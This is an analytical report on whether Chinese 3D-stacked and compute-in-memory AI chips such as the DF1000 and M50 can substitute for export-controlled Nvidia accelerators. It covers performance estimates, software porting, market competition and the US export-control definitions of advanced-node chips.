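Yield is the share of finished chips that work. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't remove the faulty dies first, so a good logic die may be bonded to a faulty DRAM die, and the factory loses both. Suppose 80 per cent of the logic dies work, and 90 per cent of the dies on each DRAM wafer. With one DRAM layer, 72 per cent of the stacks work (0.8 × 0.9). With four layers, only 52 per cent do (0.8 × 0.9⁴), before any losses from bonding. Spare memory cells can repair some of the faults.

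Logic and memory also heat up unevenly, which can warp the stack. An executive at a 3D-chip company told the Chinese technology site Leiphone that four to six layers is realistic for now (陈悦琳, *都叫3D芯片，为什么是三门不同的生意？*, 2026). At the density of Alibaba's 2022 design, six layers of DRAM over a full-size die would hold only about 38 gigabytes.

The process node limits performance because it determines how many arithmetic units fit on the die and how much power each one uses. By Dongfang Suanxin's figures, arithmetic becomes the DF1000's bottleneck at about 80 users. Raising bandwidth through better stacking makes the process node matter more. If the designers quadrupled the chip's bandwidth without changing its logic, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 20 users, and more bandwidth would not help with larger batches.

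Investors in conventional Chinese AI chips see the same constraint. Karl Li, who manages Chinese shares at Aberdeen Investments, says in Taipei Times (2026) that access to advanced-node wafers remains the key challenge, and he expects China to respond by expanding advanced-node capacity. The newspaper also reports that at Cambricon, another Chinese designer, only about 20 per cent of the dies for its best processors work. But this evidence partly helps the startups, because a 14 nm chip doesn't compete for scarce advanced wafers. An older, more mature process should also produce fewer faulty logic dies, which would offset some of the losses from stacking.

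Wei's answer to the ceiling is to use more chips. In his November 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he described a computing centre that performs 10²¹ operations a second. He said that with his approach, it would use 85 per cent less energy than a conventional centre and cost 57 per cent as much.

The 85 per cent energy saving depends on a comparison with very inefficient chips. At the 2 TFLOPS per watt that Wei claimed for his design, the centre's chips would draw 500 megawatts. Nvidia's H200s would draw about 700 megawatts for the same peak 16-bit speed, making the saving roughly 30 per cent. Saving 85 per cent would mean replacing chips that deliver only 0.3 TFLOPS per watt, less than Nvidia's V100. The centre would also need about 1.9 million DF1000s, compared with a million H200s. Using more chips can make up for a weaker manufacturing process, but only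 if China can make them cheaply and in very large numbers.

### Foreign companies can stack too

Stacking narrows the gap only to the extent that the leaders don't also do it. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Leiphone that foreign companies combine advanced packaging with 3 nm and 2 nm logic, while Chinese companies mostly do their stacking with logic at about 7 nm.

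AMD already sells PC processors with a layer of cache memory stacked on the processor die, a technique it developed with TSMC. Nvidia plans to stack several processor dies in Feynman, a generation of AI chips due in 2028, according to heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI has calculated that in 2028, TSMC's process should fit roughly twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as the best process available to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Stacking two layers of logic in Nvidia's Feynman chip would increase Nvidia's advantage from twofold to nearly fourfold. Feynman would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, while Huawei's single-layer Ascend 970 would have 137 million.

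Huawei plans to stack the logic in its own AI chips from 2030. If both companies then use two layers, stacking gives neither an advantage, and the ratio returns to about two because of the difference in process. Dongfang Suanxin would be further behind because it starts from an older node than Huawei.

Nvidia is also increasing its chips' memory bandwidth. The DF1000's claimed 6.4 terabytes a second exceeds the H200's bandwidth, but Epoch AI gives 8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's Blackwell generation and 22 for its successor, Rubin, both of which use HBM. Dongfang Suanxin plans to reach 20 with the DF3000 in late 2027. Even if it meets that target, the DF3000 will have less bandwidth than Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026.

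Heat is the weak point in the doubters' argument. According to heise, chipmakers have not yet found a mass-production method for cooling the lower dies in a stack of logic chips, and Feynman could draw more than 2,000 watts. AMD's design works because cache gives off little heat. A slower chip built for decode may be easier to combine with DRAM than a flagship Nvidia processor. Nvidia also has less reason to accept the heat because it can buy HBM. Chinese companies could therefore lead in DRAM bonded directly to logic for several years, even while their chips remain slower overall.

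Proponents can also reply that China doesn't need parity. The analysis website Geopolitical Monitor argues that Beijing's near-term aim is a "good enough" set of chips and software under its own control, even if it uses more power than Nvidia's. The argument is about Huawei's large systems, but it applies to the startups too. A Chinese hospital that uses a model to summarise records needs adequate speed at an acceptable price, and it matters little to that hospital if an American one has a chip four times as fast.

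The reply is convincing for ordinary uses of finished models. It is weaker for the companies that develop leading models. They compete directly with American labs and can use extra computing power to run more experiments and train larger models, so a gap that stays the same size still puts them at a disadvantage.

### What a customer has to port from CUDA

CUDA includes a programming language, a compiler and a large collection of libraries. Most developers describe their models in PyTorch, which calls on Nvidia's libraries to do the work. Moving to another chip means replacing or adapting the following layers:

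| Layer | What it does | Work needed on a new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets developers describe a model in Python | The supplier connects PyTorch to the chip; the customer may change a few lines |
| Operator library | Provides fast routines for matrix multiplication and other common steps | The supplier rewrites each routine |
| Custom kernels | Speed up unusual steps with small programs that the customer wrote in CUDA | The customer rewrites them |
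| Compiler and runtime | Turn the program into instructions and schedule them | The supplier builds them; the customer learns new debugging tools |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | The supplier builds it; the customer may have to divide the model differently |
| Serving or training system | Groups users' requests, or coordinates a training run | Both adapt it and test it under load |

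A model made of common operations may run after a few changes. But if one routine is missing, the model may not run, and one slow routine can delay the rest. The customer also has to check the results, because chips round numbers differently and small differences can build up over a long training run. 陈悦琳 points out that stacked chips add to the work because the software has to manage a new arrangement of memory.

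Dongfang Suanxin offers its own version of almost every layer in the table. 快科技 lists a compiler, a runtime, an operator library, a communication library and a system for training on many chips. Customers would still have to rewrite any CUDA kernels they have written.

In a promotional article on Sina Finance, *东方算芯和其他国产AI芯片比，核心优势到底是啥呀？* (2026), the contributor 赛博工位 reports that it took seven days to adapt the training of Step, a 130-billion-parameter model, to the company's chips, and that a 128-card cluster trained for 72 hours without interruption. Seven days is quick, but one model is little evidence of how long others would take, and the article omits the training speed and how much the company's engineers helped.

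The 72-hour run is a modest test. At full speed, 128 DF1000s could perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations in that time. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses all 130 billion parameters for every token could train on at most 22 billion tokens. Developers train leading models on trillions. The test is reasonable evidence that the cluster and its software can keep running for three days, but a full training run would have to avoid serious faults on far more chips or for far longer.

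Huawei's experience suggests how hard it is to build an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei released its counterpart, CANN, in 2018. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. Even with their help, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. A startup that first showed a product in July 2026 has had much less time to find faults in its software and has far fewer customers to report them.

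Houmo has an easier task because its chips only have to run finished models. 窦 reports that Houmo made its AI software open source in October 2026, including an inference framework called Lanyue. Customers can now add a missing routine themselves instead of waiting for Houmo. A laptop maker can also test a few models before a laptop goes on sale, whereas a data centre has to run whatever its customers bring.

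Proponents reply that inference in general needs less breadth than training does. A chip that only runs models doesn't have to calculate how each weight should change or keep thousands of chips in step for weeks. If a request fails, the server can run it again. A supplier can also concentrate on a handful of popular open models. Geopolitical Monitor reports that DeepSeek has published tools for running its models on Huawei's chips, but that training on those chips still seems more fragile than inference.

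This is a good argument, but inference software has to be fast as well as correct. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference framework can change the speed of the same hardware more than tenfold. Poor software could easily cancel the DF1000's one-third advantage in bandwidth over the H200. The argument also applies poorly to Dongfang Suanxin, because Wei says the company's current chips focus on training.

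### Competition from Huawei

A customer willing to leave CUDA can choose Huawei, which already produces AI chips on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will produce, but it gives Chinese programmers a much stronger reason to write for Ascend than for a startup's chip. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu are also expanding production of their own AI chips.

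Huawei has also adapted its designs to the shortage of HBM. Its Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it 128 gigabytes of cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of HBM at 4 terabytes a second and suits decode better. On paper, the 950 and the DF1000 both have about half the H100's arithmetic speed. The DF1000 has 60 per cent more bandwidth than the 950DT, but its memory capacity is unknown.

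The startups may not keep their lead in bonding for long, because Huawei is clearly working on the technique they present as their advantage. Huawei will present a custom form of HBM at ISSCC in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The design joins five wafers by hybrid bonding, includes the memory controllers and has 4,096 data lines, four times as many as a stack of HBM3. The conference paper doesn't show that Huawei has a product ready.

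The shortage of HBM is the startups' best opportunity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written when Chinese companies still had large foreign stocks of HBM, identifies HBM as the main limit on Huawei's output and describes slower kinds of DRAM as unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale. A chip with high bandwidth and no HBM would avoid that limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stocks in 2026 and Chinese HBM production to grow quickly afterwards, so that Huawei's main constraint starts to shift from memory to chip speed by 2028. On that forecast, the startups have about two years in which HBM is especially scarce.

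The startups could also sell Huawei's customers chips to use alongside Huawei's own, instead of competing for those customers. A commentator quoted by 陈悦琳 under the pseudonym Cheng Yi thinks 3D chips are most valuable alongside conventional AI processors, where they can make decode cheaper, and is sceptical of companies that present them as general replacements. For example, a Chinese data centre could use Huawei's 950PR for prefill and a stacked chip for decode, and run large models without any HBM. The two suppliers would first have to make their software work together, since the prefill chip has to pass on the key-value cache for every request.

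### Licensed Nvidia chips and what Chinese buyers choose

Nvidia was a legal competitor in China for only a short time in 2026, and it sold little. In January, BIS began reviewing applications to export the H200 case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the new policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million of the chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible.

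China was restricting purchases too. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, after Beijing approved the imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had a US license for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

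At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the estimated maximum. If each H200 counts as one H100, those chips would provide just over a third of the computing power that Huawei produces in an average quarter. Licensed Nvidia chips were therefore a smaller competitor than Huawei even at their peak.

Sales figures are a poor guide to what Chinese companies would choose freely. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only on the condition that buyers also purchased Chinese chips, in a "70:30" ratio. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

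Chinese AI developers seem to prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Epoch AI finds that they are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. Some of that training may have happened in data centres abroad. Doubters can reasonably conclude that Chinese chips owe part of their market share to policy, and could lose that part if both governments allowed free trade.

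Proponents of Chinese chips argue that a domestic supplier is safer. The first H200s arrived in August and shipments had stopped by mid-November, which was too little time to plan a large data centre around them. Geopolitical Monitor wrote before the halt that controls leave Chinese companies unable to "reliably build on the US stack", even when they can buy individual chips. A company that has adapted its software to a Chinese chip doesn't have to worry that Washington will revoke a licence for the next order.

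Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines, but if they lose access to new equipment they can usually keep producing for a while with what they have, whereas an import ban can stop chip deliveries at once. This difference is a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, but it favours Huawei at least as much as the startups.

The two sides disagree on three questions of fact. The first is how much of a restricted accelerator's work the new chips can do when they run real models. The second is whether Chinese factories can make enough of them with the equipment and materials they can get. The third is whether the US rules' measures of computing power cover these chips and, if so, what that would mean for their makers.

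## How much of a restricted accelerator's work could these chips do?

Houmo's M50 and Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 have enough published figures to be compared with controlled accelerators, the AI processors that need a US licence for export to China. The US government has agreed to license Nvidia's H200, which makes it the natural comparison for the DF1000. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. It has far less arithmetic throughput than the H200 but almost as much memory bandwidth, and it has also needed a licence since April 2025. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is the main Chinese alternative.

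### Specifications side by side

The table sets each chip's peak arithmetic beside its memory, links and power.

| | M50 | DF1000 | H20 | H200 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 100 | 520 | 148 | 989 | about 490 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 160 | not given | 296 | 1,979 | about 980 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 153.6 | 6,400 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 4,000 |
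| Memory capacity (GB) | up to 48 | not given | 96 | 141 | up to 144 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | not given | 900 | 900 | 900 | about 1,680 |
| Power (W) | 10 | not given | 400 | 700 | not given |
| Basis | announced | announced; one outlet calls the speeds measured | Nvidia's specifications | Nvidia's specifications | announced, partly derived |

The table's arithmetic and link speeds for the Ascend are Huawei's ratings for a group of 1,024 chips, divided by 1,024. Huawei rates the group at up to 1 exaflops (a million trillion operations a second) in 8-bit formats and 1.72 petabytes a second of link bandwidth. The table's 16-bit figure assumes half the 8-bit speed.

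The DF1000 is the only chip with figures described as measured. According to 快科技's *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026), tests showed 520 TFLOPS. But the article gives no test conditions, and the result is exactly the announced peak. Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak, so the article is probably repeating the specification.

The DF1000's memory capacity is unpublished, but 快科技's article allows a rough estimate. It describes a three-layer structure, which suggests two layers of DRAM on each logic die. At the density of Alibaba's 2022 chip, two full-size layers would hold about 13 gigabytes. A DF1000 with four logic dies would have about 51 gigabytes, or about 150 if newer DRAM is three times as dense. The low estimate is too little to hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, while the high one is more memory than an H200 has.

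### The decode ceiling for one user

In ordinary decoding, the chip reads every weight it uses once per token, so its highest possible speed for one user is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 gigabytes. The M50 reads 153.6 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 38 tokens a second. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 35 gigabytes, which lowers the M50's ceiling to 4.4. The same division gives these results for the other chips:

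| Model | Read per token | M50 | DF1000 | H20 | H200 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | 38 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 70 billion, 4 bits | 35 GB | 4.4 | 183 | 114 | 137 | 114 |
| 70 billion, 8 bits | 70 GB | doesn't fit | 91, if it fits | 57 | 69 | 57 |

Actual speeds are lower, because memory doesn't always deliver its full rated bandwidth and the chip does other work between reads. The ratios are more reliable than the absolute numbers. If its announced bandwidth is accurate, the DF1000 should be about a third faster than the H200 and 60 per cent faster than the H20 when serving one user.

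Doubling the speed of the M50's external memory would raise its ceiling from 38 tokens a second to 77, but faster SRAM arrays would not raise it.

The Corsair, an accelerator card from the US company d-Matrix that also computes in memory, has the same limit on a larger scale. d-Matrix's *Corsair Product Brief* (2024) lists 2 gigabytes of fast memory per card, at 150 terabytes a second, and up to 256 gigabytes of slower memory, at 400 gigabytes a second. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would need 35 cards to fit into the fast memory. One card could hold it in the slower memory, but would then produce fewer than six tokens a second.

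SRAM CIM therefore saves power and die area but doesn't remove the external DRAM limit. Stacking addresses that limit directly, which is the main reason to compare the DF1000, but not the M50, with the H200.

### Many users, long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

When a chip serves users in a batch, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once the number of users reaches the number of 16-bit operations the chip can do per byte it reads. That number is 37 for the H20, 81 for the DF1000, 206 for the H200 and 650 for the M50. At 8 bits, the M50 can do about 1,040 operations per byte.

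The DF1000 may compare worse with the H200 at 8 bits. It has no published 8-bit speed, which may mean that it does 8-bit work no faster than 16-bit work. If so, it would reach its arithmetic limit at about 41 users. The H200, which doubles its speed at 8 bits, would reach its limit at 206.

Those batch sizes leave out the key-value cache, which takes 1.3 gigabytes per user for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 4,000 tokens of context. With 8-bit weights, an H200 has 71 gigabytes left for caches, enough for 54 users. Serving that many, it reads its whole memory at every step, which takes 29 milliseconds, so each user gets about 34 tokens a second.

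In general, let B be the bandwidth, C the capacity, W the size of the weights and K the cache per user. A full chip serves (C − W) ÷ K users and needs C ÷ B seconds per step. Its total output is:

tokens per second = (B ÷ K) × (1 − W ÷ C)

The H200 gets about 1,860 tokens a second in total, the Ascend 950DT 1,580 and the H20 830. A DF1000 with as much memory as the H200 would get 2,480, but one with 96 gigabytes would get 1,330. The DF1000 would need about 112 gigabytes to match the H200. The arithmetic units of all four chips are fast enough at these batch sizes, so memory bandwidth and capacity determine throughput.

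Splitting the model over several cards makes capacity less important, because the group stores only one copy of the weights. With eight DF1000s of 50 gigabytes each, memory would allow about 4,060 tokens a second per card, but arithmetic speed would limit output to about 3,700. The figure for eight H200s is 3,460 per card. Even a DF1000 with little memory could compete in a group, provided that the cards exchange data quickly enough.

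With a context of 128,000 tokens, the same model's cache grows to 42.9 gigabytes per user. An H200 then has room for one user and produces at most 43 tokens a second. The DF1000 would produce 57 if it had at least 113 gigabytes of memory. An H20 couldn't hold both the weights and the cache. Long contexts therefore make bandwidth more valuable, and memory capacity even more so. Some newer models, including DeepSeek's, compress the cache, which reduces the need for both.

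Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. At 8 bits per parameter, the system reads only about 37 gigabytes of weights per token for a single user, but it has to store all 671 gigabytes.

Each token in DeepSeek-V3 goes to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so an expert processes tokens from one user in 32 on average. A batch must be about 32 times as large for each expert's weights to be used as often as an ordinary model's. If the DF1000 gains nothing from 8-bit formats, its arithmetic speed would become the bottleneck at around 1,300 users, and the H200's at 6,600. A server with eight cards will seldom have 1,300 simultaneous users, which favours the DF1000. A 64-card system reaches that number with only 20 users per card, and beyond it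 the H200 gains the advantage.

This also casts some doubt on Dongfang Suanxin's estimate of 20 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-V3.2. Sixty-four DF1000s could read all 671 gigabytes of the model's weights in 1.6 milliseconds. If the estimate refers to a system of that size, the rest of the time must come from a very large batch, slow exchanges between cards or inefficient software.

### Models on devices

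The M50 suits this job well. KrASIA gives its range as 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the lower end is much more practical. The M50 would generate at most 38 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.4 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Most people read about five tokens a second, so the first speed is comfortable and the second is slightly too slow. The difference in waiting time grows when a model reasons at length before answering. Even at those maximum speeds, generating 2,000 tokens would take 53 seconds with the smaller model and almost eight minutes with the larger one.

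Long conversations slow it down further. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needs about 4 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, as much memory as its weights take up at 4 bits, so the maximum speed halves to 19 tokens a second.

Mixture-of-experts models are probably the best use of the M50, because it has plenty of memory capacity for its bandwidth. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 15 gigabytes, but the chip reads less than 2 gigabytes for each token, so it could produce about 90 tokens a second.

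One use for the M50's spare arithmetic capacity is processing prompts. Processing a 2,000-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 trillion operations, which the chip could do in 0.2 seconds at peak speed, or 0.6 seconds at a third of peak.

The second use is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If each pass yields 2.5 tokens on average, the 70-billion-parameter model could run at about 10 tokens a second instead of 4.4. Checking needs extra arithmetic but hardly any extra memory reads, so it suits a chip like the M50, which has a lot of computing power relative to its memory bandwidth.

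In plain decode, however, a good laptop processor can match the M50. Apple rates its M5's memory bandwidth at 153 gigabytes a second, almost exactly the same as the M50's. Houmo's advantages are low power and separate memory that leaves the PC's own memory free. Those are good reasons for a laptop maker to buy the chip, but laptops never used controlled accelerators.

### Small servers

Houmo's larger cards come closer to doing the work of a data-centre chip. The largest, which AsianFin identifies as the LM5070, carries four M50s. If each M50 has the maximum memory, the card has 192 gigabytes of memory and a combined bandwidth of 614 gigabytes a second.

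If ten people used a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, each with a context of 4,000 tokens, the card would read 35 gigabytes of weights and 13 gigabytes of cache for each step. Each person would get up to 13 tokens a second, compared with 100 on an H200. The card's figure assumes that its four chips divide every layer evenly and exchange results without delay, but the speed of the links between them isn't public. If each chip instead handled a quarter of the layers in turn, a single user would get no more than 4.4 tokens a second.

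Power efficiency is the card's strong point. Four M50s are rated at 40 watts in total, so they read 15 gigabytes a second per watt, compared with 7 for the H200 and 10 for the H20. The lead may be smaller if Houmo's rating leaves out the memory chips. At 4 picojoules per bit, the memory traffic alone would take about 5 watts per M50.

A clinic or government office with a handful of users would need only a small part of an H20's or H200's capacity, and such a card could supply that much. The card has about an eighth of an H200's bandwidth, so replacing one H200 at full load would take about eight cards. A buyer who needs that much capacity would do better with a stacked chip or an Ascend.

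### Large-scale inference

The DF1000 competes best with the H200 at generating answers, but a commercial service also has to process prompts, where the chip's weaker arithmetic is a disadvantage. The following estimates show how many seconds of one chip's time each request takes in total, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at 8 bits. They assume peak speeds, full batches at the output rates above and no 8-bit speed-up for the DF1000.

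| Request | DF1000 with 141 GB | DF1000 with 96 GB | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000-token prompt, 1,000-token answer | 1.21 | 1.56 | 0.75 | 2.62 |
| 500-token prompt, 3,500-token answer | 1.55 | 2.76 | 1.92 | 4.44 |

On paper, a DF1000 would do roughly half to one and a quarter times as much inference work as an H200, depending on the requests and its memory capacity. With 141 gigabytes, it would handle 62 per cent as many long-prompt requests as an H200 and 124 per cent as many long-answer requests. With 96 gigabytes, those figures would fall to 48 and 69 per cent. In every case, it would handle more requests than an H20.

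The estimate overstates the DF1000's share of the H200's work, because Nvidia's mature software gets its chips closer to their peak speeds. If the DF1000 reached 50 per cent of its peak speeds and the H200 reached 75 per cent, the DF1000's share would fall by a third, to between about 30 and 80 per cent. The DF1000 would still be useful to a Chinese cloud company that can't buy H200s.

The H200 is also no longer Nvidia's newest chip. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. At that rate it could produce 114 tokens a second for one user of the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, compared with 91 for the DF1000. The B200 also has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to a footnote in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*.

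Dongfang Suanxin hopes to regain the lead with systems of many DF2000s. ITBear's *东方算芯DF2000* (2026) compares the planned 64-chip TY64 with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72. The TY64 would have 960 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth against Nvidia's 576, but only 64 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic against 360. Nvidia's 360 applies only when half of the weights are zero, and its figure for ordinary models is 180. If the TY64's figure is for ordinary models, the arithmetic gap is closer to threefold than sixfold.

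A system of 64 of today's DF1000 chips would have a bandwidth of 410 terabytes a second, 71 per cent of the GB200 system's. It would do ordinary arithmetic at 33 petaflops, 18 per cent of the GB200 system's rate.

Large systems also need reliable chips. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Chinese chipmakers told the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) that one failed card used to have little effect on an eight-card server, but can now stop a supernode, a tightly connected group of chips that often costs more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million). Stacked chips are new and run hot, so their failure rate over months of use is an important unknown for a cloud company.

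### Training

Wei told China Daily that the current chips focus on training, but the same article says the company plans next-generation chips designed for training, which implies that the DF1000 is for something else. 爱集微's launch report describes the DF1000 as suitable for both training and inference, and Mujtaba lists software for both.

The company's first delivery supports Wei's version. In 网易's *7天适配大模型、年底千卡级集群交付* (2026), vice-president Guo Wei says a customer is already using a 128-card cluster for real training. Training is an odd use for a chip that suits decode much better. The customer may have chosen it because training requires only one model to work on the chip, whereas a cloud service needs many.

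**Precision.** The DF1000 works in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 爱集微 says it also supports 32-bit arithmetic, which some sensitive training steps need. 网易 reports that all 11 of the company's BF16 tests of basic operations passed on the first attempt. Matching the peak 16-bit speed of one H200 takes 1.9 DF1000s. But developers increasingly train in 8-bit formats, as DeepSeek did for most of the arithmetic in V3, and the H200's peak speed doubles at 8 bits. If the DF1000 runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, matching one H200 would take 3.8 of them.

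Training needs far more memory than inference. A common method uses 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 12 for higher-precision copies and running averages. The 130-billion-parameter Step would therefore need 2,080 gigabytes. If this were spread evenly over 128 cards, each would need about 16 gigabytes, plus room for intermediate results.

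If the cluster trained all of Step's parameters and kept everything in the cards' own memory, each DF1000 must have more than 16 gigabytes, so it can't be a chip with only one logic die at Alibaba's density. But 网易 doesn't name the model that ran on the customer's cluster, and engineers can move part of the data to the servers' ordinary memory, which slows training.

The DF1000's links carry 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H200's. Since the DF1000 does about half as much arithmetic, it has almost twice as much link bandwidth for each operation. But it needs twice as many cards for the same job, which means more exchanges between cards and more places where one slow card can delay the rest. The 900 gigabytes a second apply only within a supernode of 64 cards, so the customer's 128-card cluster must also rely on a connection between supernodes, whose speed isn't public.

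The cluster's 128 cards ran for 72 hours without a stoppage, a total of 9,216 card-hours. By a standard statistical rule, that is too short a run to rule out an average of one stoppage every 3,000 card-hours, which would interrupt a 1,000-card cluster every three hours. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or one per 51,000 card-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 128 Nvidia cards would also usually run for 72 hours without an interruption.

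NetEase says the company plans to deliver a cluster of about 1,000 cards by the end of 2026. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 DF1000s would perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the cluster would need about six months to do the same amount of computation. A cluster of this size would suit a company that wants to train a specialised model or adapt an existing one. A developer of leading models would need many thousands of cards and much better evidence that they work together.

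### Which test would settle the matter

As of early December 2026, neither the M50 nor the DF1000 appears to have been independently benchmarked, and no customer has published measurements. NetEase reports that Dongfang Suanxin's first customer was pleased with the cluster's stability and training efficiency, but the article doesn't name the customer or give any speeds.

In October 2026, another Chinese company, Iluvatar (天数智芯), ran its new Tiangai 300 processor next to an H200 in front of journalists. The chip matched the H200 in the situations tested, according to 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*. Iluvatar organized the comparison itself and could have chosen situations that suited its chip, but a live comparison with a named competing chip is still better evidence than a specification.

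MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, would be better still. It specifies the models, the required accuracy and the response times, and Nvidia has published H200 results. Dongfang Suanxin could submit the DF1000, or let a customer run the same tests.

The most informative test would run a large mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, on a 64-card DF1000 system and on a group of H200s. Testers would add users to each system until it could no longer give every user at least 50 tokens a second. They would record the total output per card and the electricity used, with both short and long prompts. The test would reveal any shortage of memory, slow links, weak arithmetic or poor software, any of which could cancel the DF1000's advantage in bandwidth. If a DF1000 produced more than half as many tokens per card as an H200 with both kinds of prompt, it would be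 a serious substitute for the H200 in inference.

Training needs a separate test, because a chip can be good at decode and still train slowly. The most useful figure would be the average number of tokens per second that the planned 1,000-card cluster processes over several weeks of training a model of known size, including stoppages.

The M50 is much easier to check. A reviewer with a product that uses it can run an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and measure the tokens generated per second and the power drawn at the socket. A speed near 30 tokens a second would be consistent with Houmo's stated bandwidth.

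## Can the chips be made in volume under the manufacturing controls?

Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 uses manufacturing processes that US rules restrict, though not the newest ones. The rules class 14 nm logic as advanced and also cover the kind of 18 nm DRAM that Wei Shaojun proposed bonding to it in November 2025. Chinese factories can still make both with foreign machines they already own. They need imported equipment and parts to expand those lines or keep them running, and sellers need a licence for anything under US jurisdiction, which BIS normally refuses.

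### What counts as an advanced chip

As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* stood in August 2026, a chip counts as an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- logic with non-planar transistors, or made at a node of 16/14 nm or less
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more
- DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (vertical connections through the chip) per die

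BIS doesn't include this definition in its summary of the November 2026 rule's changes, at the start of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

A planar transistor lies flat on the silicon. In a non-planar one, such as the FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around it, so the gate controls the current better. Foundries generally switched to FinFETs at 16 or 14 nm, so a typical 14 nm chip meets both logic tests. A factory can't avoid the rule by renaming its process, because the rule takes its node ranges from a 2016 industry roadmap.

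In October 2022 BIS set the DRAM limit at a half-pitch of 18 nm. The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory grid. A standard DRAM cell covers about six squares, each as wide as the half-pitch. At 18 nm that is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres, and BIS put that area into the DRAM definition in December 2024.

BIS then found that 18 nm-class DRAM could have larger cells than the roadmap's formula predicts and so escape the limit. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits. By the same formula, the new cell limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm. BIS chose the new limits to cover the kind of DRAM that Wei described.

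| Design | Process | Advanced-node? |
|---|---|---|
| DF1000, logic | 14 nm | Yes |
| Houmo H30 | 12 nm | Yes |
| Wei's 2025 proposal, DRAM | 18 nm | Almost certainly |
| Witinmem WTM2101 | 40 nm | No |
| Witinmem WTM-8, flash die | 28 nm | No |
| Witinmem WTM-8, logic die | 12 nm | Yes |
| Houmo M50 | not published | Unknown |

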